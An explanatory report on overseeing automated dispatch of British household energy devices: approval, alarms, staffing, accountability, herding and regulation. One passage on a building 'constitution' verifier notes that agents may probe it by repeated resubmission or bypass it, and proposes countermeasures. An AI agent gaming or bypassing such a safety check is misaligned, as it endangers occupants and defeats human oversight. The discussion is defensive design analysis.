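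An agent would gain autonomy in steps, based on how it performed in rare and difficult conditions rather than on hours of routine operation. Staff would have to reassess it whenever its memory or tools changed, because it would no longer be the system they had tested.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that an agent is useful only if it performs the whole loop, from interpreting the goal to acting and learning from the result. This is the weakest part of their argument, because an agent that drafted a problem for an engineer to approve could still save a lot of work and would leave the engineer clearly responsible for the limits. Their framework is only a design. They present eight failure modes as predictions, and the few prototypes they cite act on simulators.

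### Machine-readable constitutions for buildings

In a related proposal, *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, Ghoroghi (2026) suggests a "constitution" for buildings where several agents serve different people. It is a set of machine-readable rules that bind every agent, whoever built it. The parties present can agree to change ordinary rules, such as a comfort band. Entrenched rules protect people who are absent from the negotiation, and changing one requires notice, consent from every class of party and human approval. A separate verifier checks each proposed command against both kinds of rule before it reaches the equipment.

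Ghoroghi describes an invented example set in an office on a summer afternoon. At 13:20 a grid agent requests a 120 kW cut in demand from 14:00 to 16:00. The ordinary comfort limit is 26 °C, which the tenants' agent may raise to 27 °C for a paid event, and an entrenched rule sets an absolute ceiling of 28 °C. The verifier's thermal model has a stated margin of 1.2 °C at 95% confidence. The verifier adds this margin to the predicted temperature when it checks the entrenched rule, but uses the central prediction for the ordinary limit because the parties to the agreement can accept that risk themselves.

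The building operator's agent first proposes cutting 150 kW. The model predicts a peak of 27.5 °C, or 28.7 °C with the margin, so the verifier rejects the plan and returns the reasons within seconds. The agent then proposes cooling the building beforehand and cutting only 120 kW. The predicted peak falls to 26.7 °C, or 27.9 °C with the margin, and the verifier accepts the plan 47 seconds after the original request.

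Whether the verifier accepts a plan depends heavily on the margin. Ghoroghi describes the 1.2 °C margin as illustrative and says real margins are commonly larger. With a margin of 1.5 °C, the verifier would have rejected the second plan too.

A command that the verifier wrongly permits is much easier to detect than one it wrongly refuses, because the building's sensors can record the resulting breach. Under the proposal, any such breach automatically opens an audit and triggers recalibration, and occupants who suffered from the heat receive compensation. If the verifier wrongly refuses a command, nobody can measure what would have happened, so an auditor has to rerun the refused plan on a more detailed model with the actual weather and occupancy, check the sensors, and look at how accurate the verifier was on accepted plans that came close to the limit. Human adjudicators decide the appeal.

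The errors also harm different people. A wrongful refusal may leave the operator with a penalty for failing to deliver, which someone can reimburse later. A wrongful permission immediately leaves occupants in an overheated room, so Ghoroghi argues for protecting them in advance through the entrenched limits and the margin.

Agents may also learn to exploit the verifier. If they can resubmit plans freely, they can find exactly what it permits and target the weakest parts of its model. Ghoroghi suggests capping the number of attempts and penalising agents whose results are persistently worse than predicted. All commands to the equipment must also pass through the verifier, and the sensors must be authenticated, or an agent could bypass it.

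No one has yet tested the scheme in a building, and it does not specify who pays for the verifier's mistakes. Ghoroghi lists the building's owner, the company that maintains the model, the agents' vendors and a shared fund as candidates, and says each constitution must name one.

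## Deciding what people approve, watch and stop

A guardrail catches only the faults that somebody anticipated. A company relies on its staff to catch the rest, so it has to decide which of the software's decisions they will see.

### The arithmetic of approval

The example fleet's 60,000 devices receive 17.28 million setpoints a day. If a person spent two minutes judging each one, 24,000 people would have to be at their screens at all times.

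Showing people only the suspicious setpoints does not solve the problem. If a filter flags 0.01% of all setpoints, it produces 1,728 flags a day, or 72 an hour. One person who spends two minutes on each can judge 30 an hour, so the backlog reaches 336 by the end of an eight-hour shift. Clearing it would take another 11 hours and would be pointless, because setpoints in this fleet expire after ten minutes.

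Three people could handle the average number of flags, but flags do not arrive evenly. If a manufacturer's cloud service fails and 4,000 batteries stop reporting, the filter may raise 4,000 flags in one run. Most flags would also be false. If one setpoint in a million is harmful, or about 17 a day, even a filter that caught all of them would raise 99 false alarms for each real one. After dismissing that many false alarms, staff would have little reason to check the next flag closely.

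People can still make the larger decisions, which are far fewer. The example aggregator changes its objective, limits or models a few times a week, and its staff can study each change before it takes effect. The aggregator makes 48 half-hourly plans a day, and checking them at five minutes each would take four hours. Staff can also watch the fleet's total output, stop the optimiser, and deal with exceptions if the software groups them by cause. The cloud failure should then appear as one exception affecting 4,000 batteries.

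### Choosing between approval, monitoring and later review

With approval, a person must agree before the software acts. With monitoring, a person watches the software act and can intervene. With later review, someone examines the records afterwards. The consultancy Frontier Economics (2026) argues that the risk of an AI application depends on its combination of uncertainty, authority, scale and consequence. One of its examples is an application that may trade within specified limits without prior approval. For a dispatch fleet, the choice between approval, monitoring and later review depends mainly on how much time a person has, whether anyone can undo the action and how much harm it could do.

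A duty manager has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a response and get the command to the devices. If these steps take six minutes, monitoring cannot prevent harm that is complete within five.

Many actions can be reversed only up to a deadline. The car in the earlier example must start charging by 04:09 to be ready at 07:00, so an automatic check at 03:30 would give staff 39 minutes to act. If the first check came at 07:00, it would be too late to have the car ready on time.

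The harm from a wrong decision depends on how many devices it affects. A wrong setpoint affects one battery, while a small error in a new forecasting model affects every device that uses its forecasts.

| Decision | Time for a person | Can anyone undo it? | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a penalty or reserve | Days | Yes, but not the charging that drivers have missed | Approval |
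| Releasing a new model | Days | Yes, by restoring the old version | Approval, then close monitoring |
| A large or unusual half-hourly plan | Until gate closure | Only by further trading after that | Approval |
| An ordinary half-hourly plan | Until gate closure | Only by further trading after that | Monitoring |
| A setpoint for one device | Under five minutes | Usually, at the next run | Later review of a sample |
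| A response to a change in frequency | Seconds at most | No | Approval of the rule in advance, then later review |

A rough calculation helps with the borderline cases. Approval is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the decision is wrong, r is the chance that the reviewer notices, L is the loss that a correction would avoid and c is the cost of the review, including any delay. Suppose one half-hourly plan in 500 is badly wrong, a careful reviewer notices 60% of the bad ones, and each would cost £15,000. A review is then worth £18 on average. Five minutes of somebody's time at £40 an hour costs £3.33, so approval pays. For a single setpoint with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a £5 loss, a two-minute review costs £1.33 and saves less than a thousandth of a penny.

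The result depends heavily on r, which may fall as approvals become routine. If reviewers notice only 10% of the bad plans, each review is worth £3 and no longer covers its cost. This is a reason to ask for fewer approvals. The example aggregator could let the software submit plans without approval unless a plan exceeds 45 MW or differs by more than 15 MW from the same half-hour the day before. The formula measures only money, so the company should not use it to decide whether to check a change that could endanger someone.

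An approval step also needs a default for when nobody answers. If the reviewer has not responded as gate closure approaches, the software could submit a plan small enough not to need approval.

Approvers need enough information to challenge what they are asked to approve. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which covers AI-supported investment decisions, recommends that decision makers see the data, assumptions and reasoning behind a recommendation. If they cannot explain or challenge it, they should not rely on it for a major investment. The same standard suits approval of a new objective or model, because the approver has days to ask questions. Meeting the standard does not prove that a new model works, so the aggregator's head of engineering still accepts some risk by signing it off.

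Later review works by sampling. If a fault affects 1% of cars, reading the complete overnight records of 300 randomly chosen cars gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. One person could read these records in a week. The review would come too late for the drivers already affected, but it could reveal a small, persistent fault that never sets off an alarm.

### Alarms and staffing

The duty manager's main display compares the fleet's output with its plan. Suppose the difference in ordinary five-minute runs is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 MW. An alarm set at 3 MW will then go off by chance about 13 times a day, and one set at 4.5 MW five or six times a week. The higher threshold disrupts the manager less and would still catch the sudden loss of 4,000 batteries exporting 3 kW each, which is 12 MW, but a loss of 500 batteries at 5 kW each, or 2.5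 MW, could go unnoticed for several runs.

An alarm on the fleet's total power will not reveal a local fault, whatever its threshold. Ten cars each charging at 7 kW can overload the equipment on their street, but their 70 kW is about 0.02% of the fleet's rating. The optimiser can also hide a fault. If one maker's cars stop charging, it may charge other cars faster and keep the total exactly on plan. The aggregator therefore needs separate alarms for each street, device maker and software version, and a count of the cars that are behind schedule.

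Every alarm should have a response written in advance. For a 12 MW shortfall, the duty manager might stop new sales, call on spare batteries and check whether the missing devices share a maker. If nobody can say what the duty manager should do about an event, the system should log it for later review instead of raising an alarm.

A desk staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year. An employee provides about 1,600 after holidays, training and sickness, so each desk needs five or six people. With two people on duty, one can investigate an exception while the other watches the fleet, which takes about 11 employees. At £60,000 each, they would cost £660,000 a year, or £11 per device for a fleet of 60,000. A company with 2,000 devices would pay £330 per device for the same cover, so it would probably have to share a control desk with other companies or restrict its software to actions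 that can safely wait until morning.

### Authority to stop without penalty

The duty manager usually has to decide whether to stop the optimiser before anyone knows what is wrong. Suppose a staged stop would leave the company 20 MWh short at an imbalance cost of £200 per MWh, or £4,000 in total, while continuing would cost £50,000 if the fault is real. The duty manager should then stop whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 8%. At a 20% chance, stopping is the right decision, even though four out of five such stops will prove unnecessary.

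A company that treats each unnecessary stop as a mistake will teach its staff to wait. The £4,000 cost of an unnecessary stop appears in the accounts at once, beside the name of the person who made it, while nobody can prove how much a justified early stop saved. The example aggregator could put in writing that a stop made in good faith has no effect on pay, bonuses or appraisal. The review after a stop would examine the alarm, the information on the screen and the threshold. If unnecessary stops become too frequent, the head of grid operations should improve the alarms.

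The rule should not protect a duty manager who ignores a clear alarm or stops the fleet for reasons unrelated to safety or service. It also has to cover people outside the control desk. A customer service agent who gets calls from 30 drivers within ten minutes about uncharged cars may discover a fault before the duty manager does, and needs a direct line to the desk.

### Taking over from the optimiser

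Nobody can operate 60,000 devices by hand, so manual operation means giving simple commands to groups, such as "all batteries in the north stop exporting". If each of five groups needed a new command every five minutes, the duty manager would have one minute per command, or six minutes if the commands changed every half-hour. One person could control the fleet this way, although it would earn less and charge cars earlier than necessary.

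The manager also takes over commitments made while the optimiser was running. If the software fails at 17:35, gate closure has already passed for the half-hours that begin at 18:00 and 18:30, so the company has submitted plans that run until 19:00. The handover screen should show those plans, the fleet's present output, any open alarms and the time at which the current setpoints expire. Because setpoints last ten minutes, the manager has until 17:45 at the latest before devices start moving to their fallback schedules. Meanwhile, the head of trading can try to buy back power that the fleet will no longer deliver.

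The UK government discusses the same problem in its scenario of a highly autonomous energy system. It suggests running software in shadow mode first, giving it responsibility in stages and keeping the option of returning to less autonomous modes. It also warns that operators who depend on AI or outside vendors may lose the expertise to diagnose failures.

Staff get little practice when failures are rare. If the example fleet needs two real handovers a year, and two of the 11 employees are on duty at any time, each person will handle one about every three years. The company therefore needs regular drills in a simulator, including some in which the handover screen is wrong or incomplete.

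### Evidence about people who supervise automation

Experiments are needed to test how well a duty manager would catch a wrong plan, and much of the evidence comes from other fields. In a well-known 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed some of its wrong recommendations even though accurate instruments contradicted them.

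Both errors can also occur in dispatch. A duty manager may assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded, or may approve a 60 MW export even though the latest telemetry shows too little stored energy to deliver it. The experiment was short and tested students rather than experienced controllers, so it is better evidence that people make these errors than of how often controllers on a fleet desk would make them.

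Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect older research on automation with recent studies of people who use chatbots and coding agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users who keep receiving requests for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced software developers also tend to take shortcuts by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests. A duty manager could similarly accept a dispatch plan because it satisfies every limit, although a limit or a battery reading may be wrong.

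People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. The aggregator could reduce this effect by showing the reviewer the weather, prices and available batteries, and asking for a rough estimate of the export, before revealing the optimiser's proposal. If the reviewer expects 30 MW and the optimiser proposes 58 MW, the reviewer has a specific difference to investigate.

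Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that prolonged use of automation weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. They recommend deliberate points of friction in the software, staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue and work that preserves people's knowledge of the task. On the fleet desk, rotation could mean an hour of watching followed by an hour of reviewing the previous night's records.

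They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train a system on the responses of inattentive supervisors. Suppose the example aggregator retrains its alarm filter on the alarms that duty managers dismiss. If tired staff dismiss real faults, the filter will start to hide similar faults, and staff will have even fewer chances to notice them. Only alarms that somebody has investigated should go into the training data.

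*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper about AI agents in general, so its conclusions may not carry over fully to dispatch. Staff at a fleet desk have an advantage over someone reading an agent's long written reasoning, because they can check the plan independently against meter readings. But serious dispatch faults may be so rare that staff find it harder to stay alert.

A company can measure how well its staff detect faults by adding simulated ones to their display. If the duty managers catch 30 of 40, their detection rate is 75%, with a 95% uncertainty range of roughly 60% to 86%. The company should also record how long each response took and how many real alarms were open at the time, because a person who catches every fault on a quiet night may miss half during a storm.

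### The Yu review of Britain's electricity networks

Lucy Yu, the UK government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, led an independent review of AI in Britain's electricity networks and published the final report, *The Grid We Need Now*, in September 2026. In the terms of reference, *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), the government asked Yu to map current uses, identify barriers, assess benefits and risks, and recommend ways to deploy AI safely. The review's scope included household flexibility as well as grid operation, but excluded endorsing particular products and assessing cybersecurity policy in detail.

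The planned method combined a literature review, case studies and consultation. Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a short note from June, describes two surveys with about 80 responses in total, one of technology providers and researchers and the other of utilities and network organisations. Yu also held four roundtables, which included agentic grid management as a topic, and more than 40 interviews with experts. This evidence shows what companies are doing and what holds them back, but it cannot show how often a control-room operator would catch a wrong instruction.

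In the interim note, Yu found that companies already use AI in several parts of the energy system, though only partially. Respondents described problems with data access, moving from trials to normal operation, skills and institutions, and governance. Companies that are unsure how to test, validate and monitor an AI system may refuse to use it even when the technology is mature. Yu also points out that these problems interact, because decentralised control works poorly when operators cannot observe the system, and autonomy brings new risks without suitable safety and assurance frameworks.

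Yu defines autonomy as allowing certain grid functions to run automatically "within defined parameters and safety frameworks". The example aggregator already treats its setpoints this way, but Yu wrote in June that for grid operation in general, such capabilities were neither mature nor common anywhere in the world. The draft agenda for a US National Academies workshop that October, *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the Electricity System* (2026), included a session on critical human roles and a discussion of whether autonomous, agentic grid operations were realistic.

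The official summary of Yu's final report, *AI deployment in electricity networks* (2025), lists four areas of recommendations: establish clear governance for increasing autonomy; move the system to AI-enabled, risk-based operation and planning; ensure consumers benefit from AI-driven flexibility; and deploy proven AI faster. According to Xinhua, Yu recommends risk-based operation by 2035 and risk-based planning by 2036, along with a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

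Risk-based operation would continuously estimate how likely disruptions are and how much harm they would do, instead of preparing for fixed worst cases. This could cut costs, but it would make supervision harder. Under a fixed rule, the example fleet never sells more than 60 MW of battery output, and anyone can see whether a plan complies. Under a risk-based rule, it might sell as much as it can deliver with 99% probability, which could be 52 MW one evening and 71 MW the next. The duty manager cannot check that probability by looking at the plan. People have to approve the acceptable risk in advance and compare the predicted failure rate with the actual one over many evenings.

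The government does not have to adopt the recommendations. It promised to respond within three months of the review ending, and plans to do so mainly through an AI for Clean Energy Strategy. According to Yu's interim note, the strategy was expected before the end of 2026.

### Supervisors who take the blame

The UK government cites a control-room operator as an example of someone who stays accountable for software they cannot meaningfully scrutinise. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers instead. Critics also call such a person a "liability sponge".

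The objection is that it is unfair to blame people for an outcome they had no real chance to prevent. A company can put someone in this position just by giving them a screen to watch and a stop button. The company may also benefit, because if it can blame a £500,000 loss on a duty manager's inattention, it has less reason to pay for better alarms or software.

Organisations can also lose much of their control over a system while remaining accountable for it. The government's document describes a large aggregator whose advanced software begins to shape what happens on a local network. The network operator, still using conventional tools, cannot fully see what is happening or respond to it, but remains accountable for the local grid.

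The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act's approach is poorly suited to systems designed to operate largely without people.

#### Oversight before the software acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that people can do much of their oversight before the system runs. They accept that a person cannot approve every action without defeating the purpose of automation, and that watching overall patterns may reveal harm too late. They propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" of rules, constraints and values that also states when the software must call for a person. After each period of operation, the person in charge inspects the results and revises the agenda.

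The idea draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which divides the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning. As automation grows, monitoring becomes harder, so planning, teaching and learning matter more. In the example fleet, the customer director plans and teaches by setting the penalty for an uncharged car. The director also learns by reading the records of cars that missed their targets. The duty manager monitors and intervenes when one of the agreed conditions arises.

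When managers delegate a task to an employee, they can ask whether the employee understands why it matters and correct any misunderstanding in conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that people delegating to an AI agent have to write those reasons down in a form that the agent can follow and people can later inspect. This is even more important with a conventional optimiser, whose only information about a driver's morning is an amount of energy and a deadline.

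Philosophical work on "meaningful human control" sets two conditions. The system must track people's reasons, meaning that it would behave differently if the reasons were different. At least one person involved in its design or operation must also understand what it can do and be in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for it. A company can test tracking by moving a driver's ready-by time from 07:00 to 05:00, running the optimiser again and checking whether the car charges earlier. The software may pass that test and still fail to track a broader reason, such as the driver's need to reach a hospital appointment even if electricity is expensive.

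Under this approach, the person who sets the agenda owes an explanation even if they were not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability. It is similar to the definition of accountability used for the fleet so far, but it concerns moral responsibility and does not by itself decide who pays compensation. They also distinguish four kinds of failure, and where to look for responsibility depends on the kind. The table applies them to the example fleet.

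| Failure | Example | Who has to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A penalty of £0.50 per kWh leaves cars uncharged during a price spike | Customer director |
| Translation | The director approves 50 pence, but the software receives half a penny | Head of engineering |
| Compliance | The software ignores a correct reserve and drains a battery | Head of engineering |
| Inspection | Records show missed targets for a month, but nobody acts on them | Customer director |

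#### Two nights on the example fleet

Suppose the electricity price feed fails at 02:00, and the software reads £1.00 per kWh for the rest of the night. The penalty for not charging is only £0.50, so the software leaves 3,000 cars uncharged. An alarm goes off at 02:05, but it is one of 72 that hour, and the duty manager, who is working alone, can judge only 30. Unless the display ranks alarms by urgency, the chance that the manager reaches a given alarm within the hour is at most 42%. In the morning, the log shows that the manager never opened the 02:05 alarm.

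The objection is right about this night, because even a perfectly diligent duty manager would have left 42 alarms unread. The anticipatory reply raises better questions about who set the alarm thresholds, who decided one person was enough, and who let the optimiser accept an implausible price. In the example company, the head of grid operations should be responsible for the alarm thresholds and shift staffing, and the head of engineering for the price check.

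Now suppose the same fault occurs after the company has improved its system. Only three alarms go off that night, and one reads "3,000 cars behind schedule: check price feed, then start charging". The two people on duty have the training and authority to act. If they leave the alarm until 05:00, it will be too late to get many of the cars ready in time. The duty manager should have to explain that delay, because they had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. The directors must still explain the penalty and the price feed.

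The anticipatory reply is therefore the better guide to assigning responsibility, but it can also move the crumple zone from the duty manager to a director. A customer director who has to approve 40 limits on a Friday afternoon, without seeing test results or being able to delay the launch, would have little more control than an overloaded duty manager. Baum and colleagues acknowledge the related danger that setting rules in advance may create an illusion of control.

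People who oversee the system in advance need the same protections as people who can stop it while it is running. The director must have enough time to study the limits, must see test results that show their effects, and must have the right to refuse without penalty. If the director refuses and the chief executive launches the system anyway, the record should show that the chief executive made the decision.

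## Preventing many devices from acting at once

Most of the limits that directors approve apply to a single home or street. Thirty thousand chargers can all stay within these limits and still disturb the grid by starting at the same moment, which engineers call herding. At 7 kW each, they add 210 MW of demand.

### Why devices switch together

Minimising cost alone does not spread demand out. Suppose power costs 10.0p per kWh in the half-hour from 01:00 and 10.1p in the next, and each of 30,000 cars needs 3.5 kWh, which takes half an hour. The optimiser starts all the cars at 01:00. Compared with starting them at 01:30, this saves 0.35p per car, or £105 across the fleet, and it creates a 210 MW step in demand.

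Devices controlled by separate companies can act at once even if the companies have no contact. Two aggregators that buy the same price forecast will tend to choose the same cheap half-hour. British prices change on the hour and half-hour, so charging tends to start and stop at those times. A fault in shared software can also affect many devices at once. If a new release has a clock error, every charger that depends on it may start at the wrong time, whichever aggregator controls it. Devices that regain power at the same time after a power cut may also resume charging together.

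The danger to the national grid depends on the size and speed of the change. Just after demand jumps by ΔP, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is 50 hertz and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines connected to the grid. If E is 120,000 megawatt-seconds, a 210 MW step lowers the frequency by 0.04 hertz per second. At that rate it would take 11 seconds to fall by 0.5 hertz, the most that NESO's licence allows, and the fastest response services deliver fully within one second. The example fleet alone is therefore manageable. Ten such fleets starting together would use up the same margin in 1.1 seconds.

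Spreading the 210 MW evenly over ten minutes adds 21 MW a minute, which gives slower services time to respond. After that, the chargers still draw the full 210 MW. A gradual start therefore protects the national frequency but does little for a neighbourhood transformer, which can overheat over several hours, so each street still needs its import cap.

### Observed and modelled effects

Many small devices can together affect the stability of a power grid, as small generators have already shown. On 9 August 2019, a power cut interrupted supply to over a million British consumers and disrupted more than 500 rail services. *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), written by Sygensys for Britain's system operator, lists generation connected through power converters as a contributing factor and notes that such equipment had once seemed too small to threaten stability. Slides from the same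 project, published by NESO, put the cost of a programme to fix vulnerable small generators at more than £30 million.

Changes between market trading periods have also disturbed the grid's frequency. In continental Europe, power stations that follow hourly schedules change their output together at the start of the hour. On 10 January 2019, one of these simultaneous changes combined with a faulty measurement to lower the frequency to about 49.8 hertz.

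In the British Electric Nation trial, demand showed a clear spike at 10 p.m. as home chargers started together, according to DriveElectric, a company that leases electric cars. The company does not say how large the spike was.

In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 British homes where an aggregator, ev.energy, scheduled each car to suit the household's tariff. A typical tariff was cheapest from 23:30 to 05:30. They fed the data into simulations of two local networks, with 120 and 205 homes.

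A new peak appeared around 01:00. When 20% to 30% of homes had an electric car, it was about as high as the usual evening peak. Above 30% it was consistently higher, and at its worst it reached 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak, depending on the network. The simulated voltage also dipped during the night and became less even across the network's three phases.

The 30% threshold was the same in all 12 combinations of network, transformer size and car location. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the threshold compares night demand with evening demand, and neither depends much on the transformer or on where the cars are. All 12 cases also used charging data from the same trial. The study modelled the effects on the network using real charging times.

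Projections for the whole country are more speculative. Sygensys used scenarios with 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain in 2035. If 2% of their 7 kW chargers switched on together, demand would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 GW. A 3.6 GW step would, by the formula above, use up the 0.5 hertz margin in about 0.7 seconds, before the fastest services could deliver fully. Random delays would make the step less abrupt, but Sygensys warns that price-driven charging could still produce rapid ramps of several gigawatts.

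The 2% figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured how likely such an event is. The project identified the risks in brainstorming sessions with industry experts, and some of its scenarios are deliberately extreme. Sygensys has a commercial interest in the problem because it develops charging technology intended to make grids more resilient.

### Remedies and their costs

The table applies the main remedies to the example fleet's chargers.

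| Remedy | Effect on a 210 MW step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay of up to 10 minutes | Demand rises by 21 MW a minute | Cars start 5 minutes late on average |
| Random delay of up to 30 minutes | Demand rises by 7 MW a minute | Cars start 15 minutes late on average |
| Ramp limit of 10 MW per five-minute run | The rise takes 21 runs, or about 1¾ hours | Some cars charge at dearer times, and the fleet responds slowly |
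| Software updates in stages, starting with 1% of chargers | A faulty first stage switches at most 2.1 MW | Repairs reach most devices later |
| Advance notice to NESO | None, but NESO can prepare | Forecasting work and less freedom to change plans |

Random delay works well for a large fleet because the individual delays average out. With 30,000 chargers and a ten-minute window, about 3,000 start each minute, and the number rarely differs from that by more than 100. The delay also shifts 17.5 MWh of charging later. If the aggregator omits this from its plan for the half-hour, its chargers will use less electricity than it told the market, and it will face an imbalance charge.

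A driver loses at most 1.2 kWh of charge from a ten-minute delay, and none if the car has time to spare. The car in the earlier example has to start by 04:09 to be ready at 07:00, so the optimiser should treat 03:59 as its latest start to allow for the delay.

A ramp limit restricts how quickly the fleet's total power may change. In the optimisation problem it is one more condition:

−R ≤ Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁ ≤ R

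Here Pₜ is the fleet's total power in interval *t* and R is the largest permitted change. If R is 10 MW, the batteries have to start exporting at 17:05 to reach 60 MW by 17:30. They release 12.5 MWh before the sale begins, perhaps at a lower price. The same limit would make Quick Reserve impossible, which requires full delivery in one minute. The head of grid operations therefore needs to allow exceptions for NESO's instructions and decide how large those exceptions may be.

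Staggering is useful for planning as well as software updates. The aggregator could divide its chargers into ten groups and send new setpoints to one group every 30 seconds, but the last group would then act on a plan nearly five minutes old. Staggering by one aggregator gives little protection if its software supplier updates all its other customers' fleets on the same night, so the contract should require the supplier to stage releases across customers.

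Giving NESO notice makes a step change predictable but does not prevent it. NESO's slides compare herding with the surges in demand that follow popular television programmes, which the control room handles by preparing for them. An aggregator can give notice of a planned change so that the control room can prepare, but it cannot give notice of a software fault.

### British rules on random delay

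Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, a smart charger must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its power. It must be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely. The delay does not apply if the user overrides it, if something else has already applied an equivalent random delay, or if the charger is providing a response service to the grid.

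The UK government's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* found that the use of functions such as random delay appeared immature. Consumers were more likely to ignore these functions than to override them, which helps if they are on by default. But some companies had read the regulations as letting users switch the delay off permanently, which the government calls a "global override". The government intended users to cancel the delay for one charging session at a time.

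The UK government's draft, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* (2026), would close that gap by restoring the delay the next time the device is used. It would also extend random delay to smart heating appliances and home batteries from 31 December 2027, and let load controllers adjust the length of the delay. BEAMA (2026), the manufacturers' trade body, argued that the government could not implement the regulations in their current form and called for targeted adjustments to minimise costs for consumers.

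The draft exempts devices from the random delay while a load controller directly controls them. A charger that schedules itself to start at midnight, when a cheap tariff begins, would wait for a random time, but the example aggregator's 30,000 chargers would follow its setpoints immediately. The exemption makes sense because a ten-minute wait would rule out the fastest grid services. But it leaves the aggregator's own ramp limit, for which the head of grid operations is accountable, as the main protection against a 210 MW step.

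The government also consulted on how devices should behave after an outage. When power returns, a device under an aggregator's control should cancel its old schedule, wait for new instructions and randomise any load that continues in the meantime. A device that loses only its connection should carry on as before. The government proposed to recommend these measures at first and make them compulsory from 2029.

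Keeping devices on their last setpoints when a network fails prevents thousands of them from changing course at once, but it conflicts with the ten-minute expiry on setpoints, which protects battery reserves in the example fleet. The aggregator can keep the expiry and still avoid a simultaneous change by staggering when devices switch to their fallback schedules.

### Cyber duties for large load controllers

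Anyone who gained control of an aggregator's systems could deliberately switch its devices on or off together. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) therefore plans stricter security duties for the largest companies. Its *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation that ran from June to September, explains how the duties would work once Parliament passes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

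DESNZ developed the 300 MW threshold with NESO. At that size, a compromised controller could affect a grid that is already vulnerable. A company's total is the combined maximum rated capacity of every relevant device it controls, even if it never uses all of that capacity at once. Home batteries, car chargers and electric heating count, as do public chargers and large grid batteries.

The example fleet's 330 MW meets the threshold, although its 210 MW of chargers alone would not. If the fleet lost about 4,300 chargers, it would fall below 300 MW and its operator could ask to leave the regime. Rated capacity can also understate a fleet's effect on the grid. A battery that switches from exporting 5 kW to importing 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW, so the example fleet's 100 MW of batteries could cause a 200 MW swing.

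A company above the threshold would have three months to notify DESNZ. It would have to manage security risks, limit the effects of incidents and report significant ones. Each year it would send Ofgem an assessment of its own security and a plan for closing any gaps. These duties would replace the cyber conditions of its load control licence, but the other licence conditions would still apply.

DESNZ proposes to give companies until the end of 2029 to meet the full security profile, with formal checks from 2030. It expects the complete regime to be in force in 2028 at the earliest. The government's central estimate is that the duties would cover 11 companies in the first year, with a range of 8 to 22, and cost businesses £40 million over ten years. DESNZ had no real cyber attacks on load controllers to learn from, in Britain or abroad, so it based the profile on an analysis of how losses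 could occur.

The threshold applies to each company separately. Two unrelated aggregators with 290 MW each would both fall below it, although together they control 580 MW. The rules partly address this by covering intermediaries that adjust or process control signals. A software company that issues setpoints for five fleets of 100 MW would be covered even if none of its customers were. A company that sells the same price or weather forecast to all five would not be covered, because it sends no control signals. A large aggregator would not clearly breach these duties if its ordinary, secure optimisation made many devices act at once, since the duties concern the security of its systems.

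### When several compliant fleets cause harm

Four aggregators might each control three 7 kW chargers on a street where the transformer has 60 kW to spare, without knowing about each other's cars. If all 12 cars start charging at 01:00, they draw 84 kW and overload the transformer. Each aggregator can truthfully argue that the overload would have happened without its cars, because the other nine draw 63 kW. None of the four would therefore be responsible under a rule that holds a company responsible only if the harm would not have occurred without its action.

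The network operator can avoid this by dividing the capacity in advance. If each aggregator has a cap of 15 kW, one that draws 21 kW has exceeded it and has to explain why. The drawback is that capacity may go unused, for example when one aggregator's cars are away, unless the network operator reallocates it.

Samende and colleagues propose a more flexible version in which the network operator gives each aggregator a capacity band based on past demand and current conditions. The operator pays the aggregator for staying below its allocation and for spreading demand more evenly, and may withhold some of the payment after a breach. Ideally, demand stays between 40% and 70% of the allocation. They describe how to implement the scheme but report no results on how much it reduces the peaks.

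Any such scheme depends on the network operator knowing where the devices are. Households must notify the operator of new chargers and heat pumps, but Alilat and Ahmed point out in *Electric Vehicle Chargers and Grid Stability* that the operator cannot detect clusters when households fail to do so. An aggregator knows where its own devices are and could tell the operator.

NESO can see the national grid's frequency and each market unit's total output, while each aggregator sees only its own fleet. DNV's *Operational Metering Requirements* (2025), a study for NESO, confirmed that the metering data behind NESO's view is crucial for meeting security standards, but found that 1% accuracy and readings every second were costly for devices below 1 MW. It recommended setting the accuracy requirement for the whole portfolio rather than for each device. NESO would then see each fleet's total, but not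 that three fleets had moved together because they used the same forecast.

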